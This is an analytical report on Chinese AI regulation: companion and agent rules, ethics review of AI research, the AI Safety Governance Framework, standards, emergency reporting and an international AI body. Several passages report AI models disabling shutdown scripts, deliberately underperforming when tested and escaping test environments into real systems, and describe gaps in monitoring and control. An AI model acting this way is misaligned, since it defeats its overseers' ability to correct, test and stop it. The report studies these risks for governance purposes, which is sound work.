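### Why agents received only guidance

The CAC does not seem to have explained publicly why it made binding rules for companions but not for agents. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an official said the April Measures aim for sound development and regulated use. In the Q&A on agents, an official named more alarming risks, saying that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions bring privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour (行为失控). The official proposed to "coordinate development and security". The Q&A also cited the State Council's target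 that more than 70 percent of potential users should adopt agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

Commentators mostly attribute the light treatment of agents to industrial policy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation of the Opinions, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the Opinions came just over two weeks after the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, and infers that Beijing now treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

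Beijing's support for agents doesn't by itself explain why they have no binding rules, because it also supports companion apps, which do. Dong and Wang point out that the State Council's AI Plus opinions call for faster development of companion applications.

Visible harm explains more of the difference. Han Kun wrote in January that extreme incidents reported in the media had made regulating AI companions more urgent. In the United States, families were suing OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots they blamed for dangerous dependence and suicides. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. She finds that the American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and protects their ties to other people. This approach helps explain why the Measures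 restrict flattery and dependence even when nobody's life is in danger.

The division of work between ministries probably mattered as well, although no official has said so. A companion chatbot talks to the public, and the CAC has regulated such services for years. An agent may help approve loans, run part of a power grid or read medical scans, where other regulators already have authority. For sensitive sectors, the Opinions say the CAC and the relevant regulators should jointly decide where agents may be used. Many more than five agencies would have had to sign a binding rule covering all these uses. The Opinions also call for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, so the three bodies may see guidance as a first step.

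### How far the CAC has moved beyond online content

The April Measures take the CAC some way past its original work. It now regulates how long people talk to a machine, what the machine's designers may aim for, and when a company must call a user's family. By late April it had also asked for comments on draft rules for avatars, which it calls "digital virtual humans". Han Kun's lawyers see these texts, along with new standards for humanoid robots, as layers of one system for controlling how human-like machines influence people.

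The legal basis weakens as the CAC moves further from regulating content. The laws cited in the Measures support the duties on personal data and minors well enough, but they offer less clear grounds for protecting a healthy adult from becoming fond of a chatbot. The December draft cited four more laws and regulations, including the Civil Code. Han Kun attributed the long list to the lack of a national AI law. The final version cites the amended Cybersecurity Law but doesn't mention its AI article. A company could argue that some duties lack a basis in higher law, but the five signatures on the Measures and the removal of Doubao's characters suggest that companies would rather comply.

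The May Opinions cover many more subjects, including payments, industrial machines and government decisions, but give the CAC no new power over them. They divide agents by risk. For entertainment and office work, they rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. For sensitive sectors, they mention filing, testing and product recalls, which regulators are to impose "in accordance with laws" and standards. Geopolitechs expects developers in finance or medicine to face much stricter requirements as a result. That is plausible, but another instrument would have to set those requirements, such as the mandatory standards that the Opinions propose for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

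### Permissions, takeover and shutdown

The Opinions are most specific about permissions. Developers should separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and have the final say over it, and an agent should not go beyond what the user has authorised. For example, a payment agent could compare prices freely but ask before spending money. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group.

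The Opinions say less about human takeover. They call for tools that detect, intervene in and block an agent's improper behaviour and help systems recover, and for people and machines to review and intercept actions together. These are goals for research and industry. The Opinions do not require companies to ensure that a person can take over from a running agent, and they contain no duty to build or test a way of shutting one down.

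The April Measures are stricter on this point. When a user asks to leave a companion service, the company must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If the company finds a major safety risk, it must take steps such as restricting functions or suspending the service. These duties were written for people who cannot stop using a chatbot, and they apply to an agent only if it also offers continuing emotional interaction.

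The Opinions extend their safety principle to research and development, which the generative AI measures don't cover. But they also promote agents that take part in every stage of writing software, and set no conditions for a laboratory that uses such agents to build its next model. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrolled agents are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut the system down. But the Opinions let companies decide whether to impose those limits.

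## Ethics review of AI research

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not the CAC, now leads ethics review of AI research. The Ministry of Science and Technology introduced the review procedure for research in general. A company that trains a model without offering it to the public is probably exempt from the 2023 generative AI measures, but it may still have to put the project before an ethics committee.

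### Which laboratories need a committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the general rules, the trial Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*), in 2023. The other bodies included the education, industry and health ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science commission of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC. The Measures took effect on 1 December 2023.

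Chinese ethics review used to concentrate on medicine and the life sciences. The law firm Han Kun explains in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023) that officials widened it as AI and gene editing developed, but that earlier documents were mostly general guidance and hard to put into practice. Li (2023) reports in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* that a science ministry official called the new text "comprehensive and generic".

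The Measures cover research on people, their personal data or animals. They also cover other work that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Training a large model could fall under them because the training data includes personal data or because the model might affect public order.

An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "ethically sensitive" fields (科技伦理敏感领域). The Measures do not define these fields, so a company has some room to argue that its work is not sensitive. A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists and experts in ethics and law. Some must come from outside the organisation, but the Measures do not specify how many, so one or two would apparently be enough. An organisation without a suitable committee must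 ask a qualified committee elsewhere to do the review.

The head of a project assesses its risks and applies to the committee before the work starts. The committee normally decides within 30 days. At least five members must meet, and two-thirds of those present must agree. They can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. For AI, they check whether the design follows principles such as fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability, and whether the emergency plan is reasonable. They normally review an approved project again at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

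### When outside experts must agree

Some research needs a second review by experts whom the government chooses. Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, describes this as a check on activities with "relatively high" ethical risks. The Measures list seven kinds, four of them in biology and medicine, such as research that changes the genes of human embryos. The other three concern AI wholly or in part:

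- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

A provincial department or national ministry assembles at least five experts from outside the company committee that approved the project. The experts check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of them must agree. The government normally replies within 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

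Leaving the final decision with the committee may help avoid a legal problem, since permission from the government department itself would look like a licence. But an organisation that starts listed research without passing both reviews breaks the Measures, so the difference is mostly formal for the company.

### Whether a frontier model is on the list

The public opinion category is the more promising one for frontier AI. It covers development (研发) and depends on what a system can do, so in principle it applies before anyone outside the company has used the model. A large language model that can write persuasive political text for millions of people plausibly qualifies, even if it runs only on the developer's own servers.

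A company could argue that a model outsiders cannot use does not mobilise anyone. The filing rules use nearly the same phrase, and officials have applied it there to services open to the public. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a model must have both of the listed abilities or only one. The Chinese text joins them with 和, normally "and", while the filing rules have "or". Translators differ on this too. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a later draft, refers to systems that can "mobilize public opinion or channel social consciousness". A general-purpose chatbot would probably qualify under either reading, but a model trained only for mathematics or software might not qualify under either, even though it could be among the most dangerous if it escaped its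 operators' control.

The category on autonomous systems fits frontier training less well, although it sounds closer to loss of control. It covers systems meant for (面向) risky settings, which most naturally describes a self-driving car or a program that chooses medical treatment. A general-purpose model has no particular setting when training begins. An AI agent that writes code inside the company is harder to classify. It may be highly autonomous, and 安全 means security as well as safety, so an agent with access to important computer systems could arguably qualify. Whether it does depends largely on whether officials regard an AI laboratory as a risky setting.

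Running a finished model inside a company is even less certain to need review, because the list covers developing systems and does not mention using them. If engineers use the model to build its successor, that project may need its own review, but staff who only use it for office work are probably not doing research. The head of an approved project must still report changes in risk, so the committee should learn of new dangers.

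A frontier developer probably has to put its training projects through an ordinary ethics review, and there is a fair chance they will need expert review too. But the company's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list. If the committee reads both categories narrowly, the government might never hear of the project.

### The industry ministry takes over AI

On 7 August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI, and the final version followed in early April 2026. The CAC was second among the eleven bodies named on the draft. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis by a European project that follows Chinese standards, places it eighth of ten in the final list. The lower position may only reflect protocol, since the industry ministry comes first and the other State Council ministries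 follow in roughly their usual order. Still, the CAC clearly took part in these rules without leading them.

The science ministry continues to coordinate ethics oversight for all research. The industry ministry, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI. It also interprets the new rules, while the science ministry interprets the 2023 Measures. The two ministries and other departments draw up the list of AI projects that need review by outside experts. The list repeats the three AI categories from 2023 and adds none for general-purpose models.

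The full Chinese text, reprinted by 中科院物理所 (the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), gives more detailed questions about AI that committees must ask, including whether a system stays reliable in open environments and extreme situations, and whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. Committees also look for a monitoring plan, an emergency plan and logs of what happened at each stage. The users of an unreleased model are the company's own staff, so these questions are relevant to whether people inside the laboratory remain in control. But the rules set no passing standard and specify no test for a model that hides what it is doing, so a committee could accept a written assurance.

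The final version also dropped a useful requirement. The draft required applicants to assess risks from a system's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but they now have to assess only the risks from its expected applications. A developer could therefore describe a model as a coding assistant and spend little time on whether someone might use it to attack a power grid.

The final text's provision on committees refers back to the 2023 condition about sensitive fields. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reads this as requiring a committee at every university, research institute and company developing AI, which seems too broad a reading. Local governments and ministries can set up service centres to review projects for organisations without a capable committee. A centre may not do both the first review and the expert review of the same project, a safeguard the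 draft lacked.

Article 26 allows a project to skip review by outside experts if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval and that procedure covers ethics. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the rules, the industry ministry's science department says this reduces the burden on companies. A public chatbot may be able to rely on its filing with the CAC, but a model that the company never releases has no such filing, so it needs the expert review if it is on the list. Expert review may therefore matter most for models that the CAC's rules do not cover.

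The text of the rules does not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, though Geopolitechs writes that they now must.

### Legal basis and penalties

Both sets of rules are probably normative documents, despite the title "measures". The science ministry's web page shows that it issued the 2023 text with a notice and a file number, not a signed order. Several of the issuing bodies, such as the China Association for Science and Technology, are not government departments. The 2026 text took effect on the day of issue, and the industry ministry describes it, like the guidance on agents, as "jointly issued".

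The duties therefore depend heavily on higher law. Both texts cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and a 2022 policy on science ethics from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. According to the notice for the 2023 Measures, the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, approved them. Research oversight and online services have different lead ministries, but the Party backs both in much the same way.

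Neither text sets its own fines. The 2023 Measures list violations, including starting without approval, exceeding the committee's approval and obtaining approval by deception. They leave punishment to "laws, administrative regulations and relevant provisions". The 2025 draft for AI named only the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The final version adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, the three statutes that the CAC used against DiDi. A laboratory that trained on illegally collected personal data could therefore face CAC enforcement. One that skipped the review would be harder to punish under those three statutes unless it had also breached a duty they impose.

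Under the 2023 Measures, a company is the first to investigate its own violations. If the company or its head is the suspect, its supervising body investigates, or the provincial science department if it has no supervising body. Anyone may report a violation to the company or to the authorities, so an engineer with concerns can bypass the ethics committee.

In its April explanation, the industry ministry mentioned no company that it had punished, and officials have publicised building the system far more than any penalties. On 9 May the ministry announced a pilot for provinces that host national AI innovation zones. The ministry asked them to refine local rules, help organisations set up committees and turn experience into technical standards, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). On 26 August the ministry said it was organising AI ethics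 reviews in several cities, as Beijing News reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026).

The pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* explains that each province had to carry out at least three expert reviews, and that the ministries would use the results to help update the list. Three reviews in six months is a very low target for provinces with large AI industries. It suggests that outside review of AI projects was still rare more than two years after the 2023 Measures took effect, although the ministry may only have wanted a minimum that every province could meet.

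### How strong a check this is

The case for the procedure is that a committee can stop a project before training begins, long before the CAC would see a finished product. The organisation must also register a listed project on a national platform within 30 days of approval and report on it every year, so the ministries could learn about an unreleased model. Geopolitechs calls the procedure a "quasi-administrative approval process" and compares the continuing supervision to that of medicines. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, 2024) praises the 2023 Measures for making organisations clearly responsible and for introducing the list and the expert review.

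A company's own committee is arguably a weak check on the company. The company pays for the committee's work and appoints its members, most of whom can be company employees. The rules require the company to protect the committee's independence, and members who abuse their position can be punished. But a committee that refused to let a laboratory train its most important model would be stopping work on which its colleagues' jobs depend, and it could more easily decide that the project is not on the list.

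Early review is also limited because a committee can read the plan before training but cannot test the model, and some dangerous abilities may appear only during training. Follow-up reviews take place yearly, or every six months for listed projects, which may be too late for a laboratory that finishes several models in that time. The duty to report new risks could fill the gap, but only if developers look for those risks and tell the committee what they find.

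Officials have also cited other dangers. In its explanation, the industry ministry mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and Xinhua's report on the pilot adds emotional dependence. *China’s trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, attributes the risk to badly designed algorithms and human misuse. A committee that followed these examples would check training data for bias but might never ask whether the model could act against its operators.

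The expert review answers part of the objection because the company does not choose the experts. For a private laboratory, however, the provincial government organises the review. Only central state-owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to a national ministry. Provincial officials often want their local AI companies to grow, and they may delegate the review to a service centre. Some local governments interpret the duty broadly. Chongqing's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), for example, explicitly brings the development, supply and use of AI under ethics review. A national list that named the training of very large models would do more, since a committee could hardly claim that such a project was not covered. The industry and science ministries can add that category without waiting for the legislature.

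## Loss of control in China's safety framework, standards and emergency plans

The rules on ethics review do not specify a test for a model that hides what it is doing. The CAC's technical experts have written about such models at some length, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which first came out in September 2024 and has had a new version every September since. The latest version describes models that refuse to shut down and that deceive their testers. The framework is not binding, so a duty to act on it would have to come from a standard or from China's emergency rules, and both deal mostly with other dangers.

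### Who writes the framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance. It worked on version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, with companies, research institutes and two bodies attached to the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on version 2.0, according to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei among that version's contributors.

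Sheehan and Singer think that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. Their argument probably holds for version 3.0, which the CAC released at the same event. The framework may also be meant for foreign readers. The first two versions came with an official English translation, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after it appeared, when reporters asked about American warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Because its main audience is probably domestic, the framework is decent evidence of what the agency's experts worry about, but it is weaker evidence of what the agency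 will require.

### How the warnings changed in two years

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, is vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no Chinese-language definition of the term for AI. In general use, it can mean that something stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A self-driving car with a faulty sensor would be out of control in the first sense, so an official who promises to prevent 失控 may only mean that such products should be reliable.

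Both ideas appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). One passage describes failures in fields such as transport and finance after improper use or an outside attack. Another, under ethical risks, describes a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The measures against ethical risks hardly address this danger. One is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The other is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety should have emergency controls, which might help once something has gone wrong there.

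Elsewhere in version 1.0, TC260 made a more useful proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and to require protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. This could cover a powerful model before release. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and the CAC's filing rules still depend on what a service offers the public.

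Version 2.0 added a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then acquires resources and seeks power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which retells a Reuters report. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. A new appendix on trustworthy AI says that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called the new principle a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reported. Officials are now willing to discuss far more than before, but a circuit breaker helps only if developers install it and the model cannot disable it.

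TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the problem as a defect of present models. The drafters write that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage gives three kinds of reported incident:

- some models received an order to shut down and carried on with their task by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
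- some noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done;
- some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and entered real systems outside.

The drafters name no companies, but the last item resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The drafters also write that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether it will advance faster than they can foresee and control.

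An appendix to the new advice tells organisations to give each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and to have a person approve risky operations. When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any of its processes still running. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares this to the way a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These controls are sensible for an agent that makes mistakes or is taken over by an attacker, but they are less reliable against the models in the boxed passage, which look for ways around their restrictions.

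Such models are only one of the framework's concerns. Version 3.0 calls innovation the first priority and covers biased data, robot accidents and much else. It also counts foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk inherent in AI. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and expected control of political content to stay first among them. But TC260 discussed loss of control as a distant possibility in 2024, and in 2026 it was describing specific incidents. On 1 September 2026, a CAC official, Wang Lihong, also called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India.

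### When a standard binds

杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen agreed with the interviewer that the framework was not a mandatory law, but called it a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies. He also expected companies that followed it to gain their customers' trust. A company that needs the CAC to accept its next filing has some reason to follow the framework, but the agency could not punish the company merely for ignoring it.

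TC260 can give the same ideas more force by turning them into standards, which come in several kinds:

| Kind of text | Force | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National standard, GB | Mandatory | Labels on AI-generated content |
| National standard, GB/T | Recommended, but officials may rely on it | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services |
| National guidance document, GB/Z | Guidance | GB/Z 185-2026 on the identity of agents |
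| TC260's own technical documents | Reference | The framework; the guide to AI emergencies |

In January 2025, soon after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of existing and future standards needed to carry out the framework. Version 2.0 proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with its AI Risk Management Framework, a similar voluntary document. Version 3.0 has five risk levels, and regulators in each industry are supposed to work out the details.

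Labelling of AI-generated content is the best example of a standard being written quickly. Version 1.0 called for standards on visible and hidden labels in September 2024, and a mandatory standard took effect a year later. But the CAC published its draft labelling rule within a week of the framework, so it had already decided to regulate labels. This shows that TC260 works fast when it writes the technical part of a rule the CAC already wants. The CAC has not proposed a rule on models that resist shutdown, so a standard on them could take much longer.

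However, Outlook India reported in September 2026 that drafting had begun on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could make the framework's advice on permissions and human approval binding on every company it covers. How far it addresses loss of control will depend on whether the drafters include agents that a laboratory uses only internally, and whether they require tests or just a description of safeguards.

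### What GB/T 45654-2025 tests

The most important standard for chatbots is currently GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It was published in April 2025, took effect that November, and developed from a similar document TC260 issued in 2024. Although the standard is only recommended, a company that ignored it would struggle to convince officials that its security assessment for filing was adequate.

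The standard covers training data, the model and the running service. It lists 31 risks in five groups: unlawful or harmful content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable service. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), who summarise these groups in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that the current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do little to prevent catastrophes.

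The testing method suits these risks. Under the 2024 document, a company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The company also had to draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and show that the model refused 95 percent of them. The model could refuse no more than 5 percent of another set of questions that it should answer, so that companies could not pass with a model that refused everything.

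A bank of questions with acceptable answers reveals very little about loss of control, because a model that gives polite, lawful answers can still disobey its operators when it has tools and a task. It does not test for resistance to shutdown, self-replication or deception. To test for resistance to shutdown, testers give the model a task, tell it that it will be switched off, and watch whether it interferes. For self-replication, they give it access to a computer and see whether it can copy itself to another one and keep running. Deception is the hardest to test for, because testers have to compare how the model behaves when it seems not to have detected that it is being watched with how it behaves otherwise.

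No Chinese standard in force in early November 2026 appears to require tests for self-replication, deception or resistance to shutdown. Officials acknowledge gaps in much simpler testing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an expert from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. That system could also be used for loss-of-control tests if a standard specified them.

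China has some of the necessary expertise. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk. One concern was how often the models gave complete attack code to people without expertise. The tests covered misuse, in which a model does what a malicious user asks, so they would not detect a model that acts against its users.

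Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to write safety policies in advance. Each policy would state which dangerous abilities the company tests for, which results cross a threshold, and which safeguards then apply. They think the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 show that Chinese regulators are willing to set standards of this kind. That is a fair point about the regulators' methods, but the pass marks work partly because officials know which answers they want, and nobody has agreed on what score would be safe in a test of whether a model deceives its operators.

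### Emergency plans and incident reports

China's emergency planning has included AI since February 2025, when a new national emergency plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Version 3.0 of the framework repeats these three elements under its principle on loss of control.

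Zhang and colleagues take the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The plan may not support that reading, because it lists AI alongside data security as well as earthquakes, and a government can monitor something without expecting a disaster from it. Xi's instruction is better evidence that the leadership wants to prepare for AI emergencies, though he did not say which ones.

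TC260 gave companies more detailed advice in a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guide, companies should prepare and train beforehand, monitor their services and give early warning, contain incidents, and then repair the damage and review their response. TC260 also recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

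The ten categories come from a 2023 general standard on cybersecurity incidents. Tampering, hidden backdoors and AI-generated attacks fit them easily. If a model escaped and broke into another company's network, the victim could report it as an ordinary cyberattack. But a model that hid its abilities during a test would not damage any system, so a company following the guide might not treat that as an incident.

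The binding rules on reporting have the same gap. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents, and the CAC's reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set the deadlines. For incidents above the lowest level, operators of critical infrastructure have at most one hour to report and most other companies have four. The measures cover harm to networks, information systems, data and the services that run on them, whether from an attack, a defect or human error. They don't require a laboratory to report a model's failed attempt to copy itself.

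Other governments give companies longer to report, but some cover dangers closer to loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the risks its frontier AI law covers include models that evade their developers' control. China's four hours would be more useful in a fast-moving emergency. Near misses matter more for prevention, though, because they can show that a model is dangerous before it harms anyone outside the laboratory. (How Beijing might notify Washington of an incident is a separate question from what companies must report at home.)

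The Emergency Response Law gives the government its strongest powers. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security, and divides the response into the same phases as TC260's guide. During an emergency, authorities may restrict the use of equipment and facilities and stop business activities that could spread the harm. If a threat to public security arises, they may also control an area's electricity supply. They could probably use these powers to switch off a data centre where a runaway model was operating, although no provision specifically covers this. Doing so would help much less if the model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

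The NPC Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, in a single decision that changed fifteen laws. Xinhua named the law in its report on the session but did not describe the amendment or connect it with AI. Decisions that change this many laws at once usually make limited or technical corrections, so this one is unlikely to have introduced a new policy on AI emergencies. A clause of the amendment may still matter for AI, but the vote alone is not evidence that one does.

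### Company promises and safety institutes

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised "alignment checks", which presumably test whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

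A new version followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and five more companies signed it. It calls for signatories to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, and the passages they quote do not mention a model acting against its developers.

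DeepSeek, one of the signatories, seems to have gone further in practice, reportedly testing its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It published no results, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed. A promise to test is also worth less when the company does not commit in advance to stop if the tests produce a given result.

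The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed such commitments in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. For cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, the framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework is much closer to what someone worried about frontier AI would want than anything in GB/T 45654-2025, but it is a voluntary template for other developers.

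The China AI Safety and Development Association, which convened the July session on company commitments, brings together existing universities and research institutes. Geopolitechs calls it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. The association is not a regulator, and the commitments do not let it enter a laboratory to test an unreleased model. Geopolitechs also predicted in 2025 that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization would replace the association as China's main channel for AI safety governance. The new organization would be more prominent internationally, but China would not necessarily gain a domestic institute that tests models.

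In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, which made the need for independent testing clearer. Moonshot did not respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to Outlook India. The incident made it harder to treat escape from tests as a problem only with American models. A foreign government's institute brought it to light, and China's own safety bodies were not known to have published a similar finding about the model.

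### The World Internet Conference report

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, which has close links to the CAC, went further than Chinese standards do. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the option of human takeover, reduced functions, a return to an earlier version, or shutdown. It counts deception, self-replication and loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the catastrophic and existential risks.

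The CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government began hosting the conference in 2014 as an annual event in the town of Wuzhen. It became an international organisation in 2022. Its five founding members included CNCERT and the China Internet Network Information Center, both under the CAC. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, became its chairman. Ren Xianliang, a former deputy director of the CAC, became its secretary-general and contributed to the report.

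The report, however, came from a programme led by Zeng Yi, who works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It is not a CAC document. The people listed as contributing or commenting include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but none from ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot. According to an explanatory note, the analysis is the writing group's scholarly judgement and does not represent the position of any person, institution or country.

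The writers are also cautious about how urgent these dangers are. They consider crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing problems because these already cause considerable harm. They think people still understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe. That uncertainty supports testing before deployment, since waiting for better evidence could mean waiting for an accident, but it also gives a ministry with limited staff a reason to deal with fraud and deepfakes first.

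They compared how well 24 countries were prepared, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 percent had them for controlling what deployed systems may do. China's gap on near misses is therefore common. The CAC could close part of it by asking TC260 for a standard that defines which behaviour laboratories must report when they test systems.

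## The treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization

The National People's Congress (NPC) has passed no general AI law, but in November 2026 its Standing Committee ratified a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The decision, published by Xinhua, is a single sentence approving the agreement that a Chinese government representative had signed on 16 July.

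### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Vladimir Putin endorsed the idea in talks with Xi Jinping the following February, and in June the government said it was speeding up preparations (CGTN, 2026). No country formally announced that it would join before the signing ceremony, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

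China and 28 other countries signed the treaty at the ceremony on 16 July. Others signed later, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, and the organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November. That day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to ratify, and called this proof of its sincerity and firm commitment (Xinhua).

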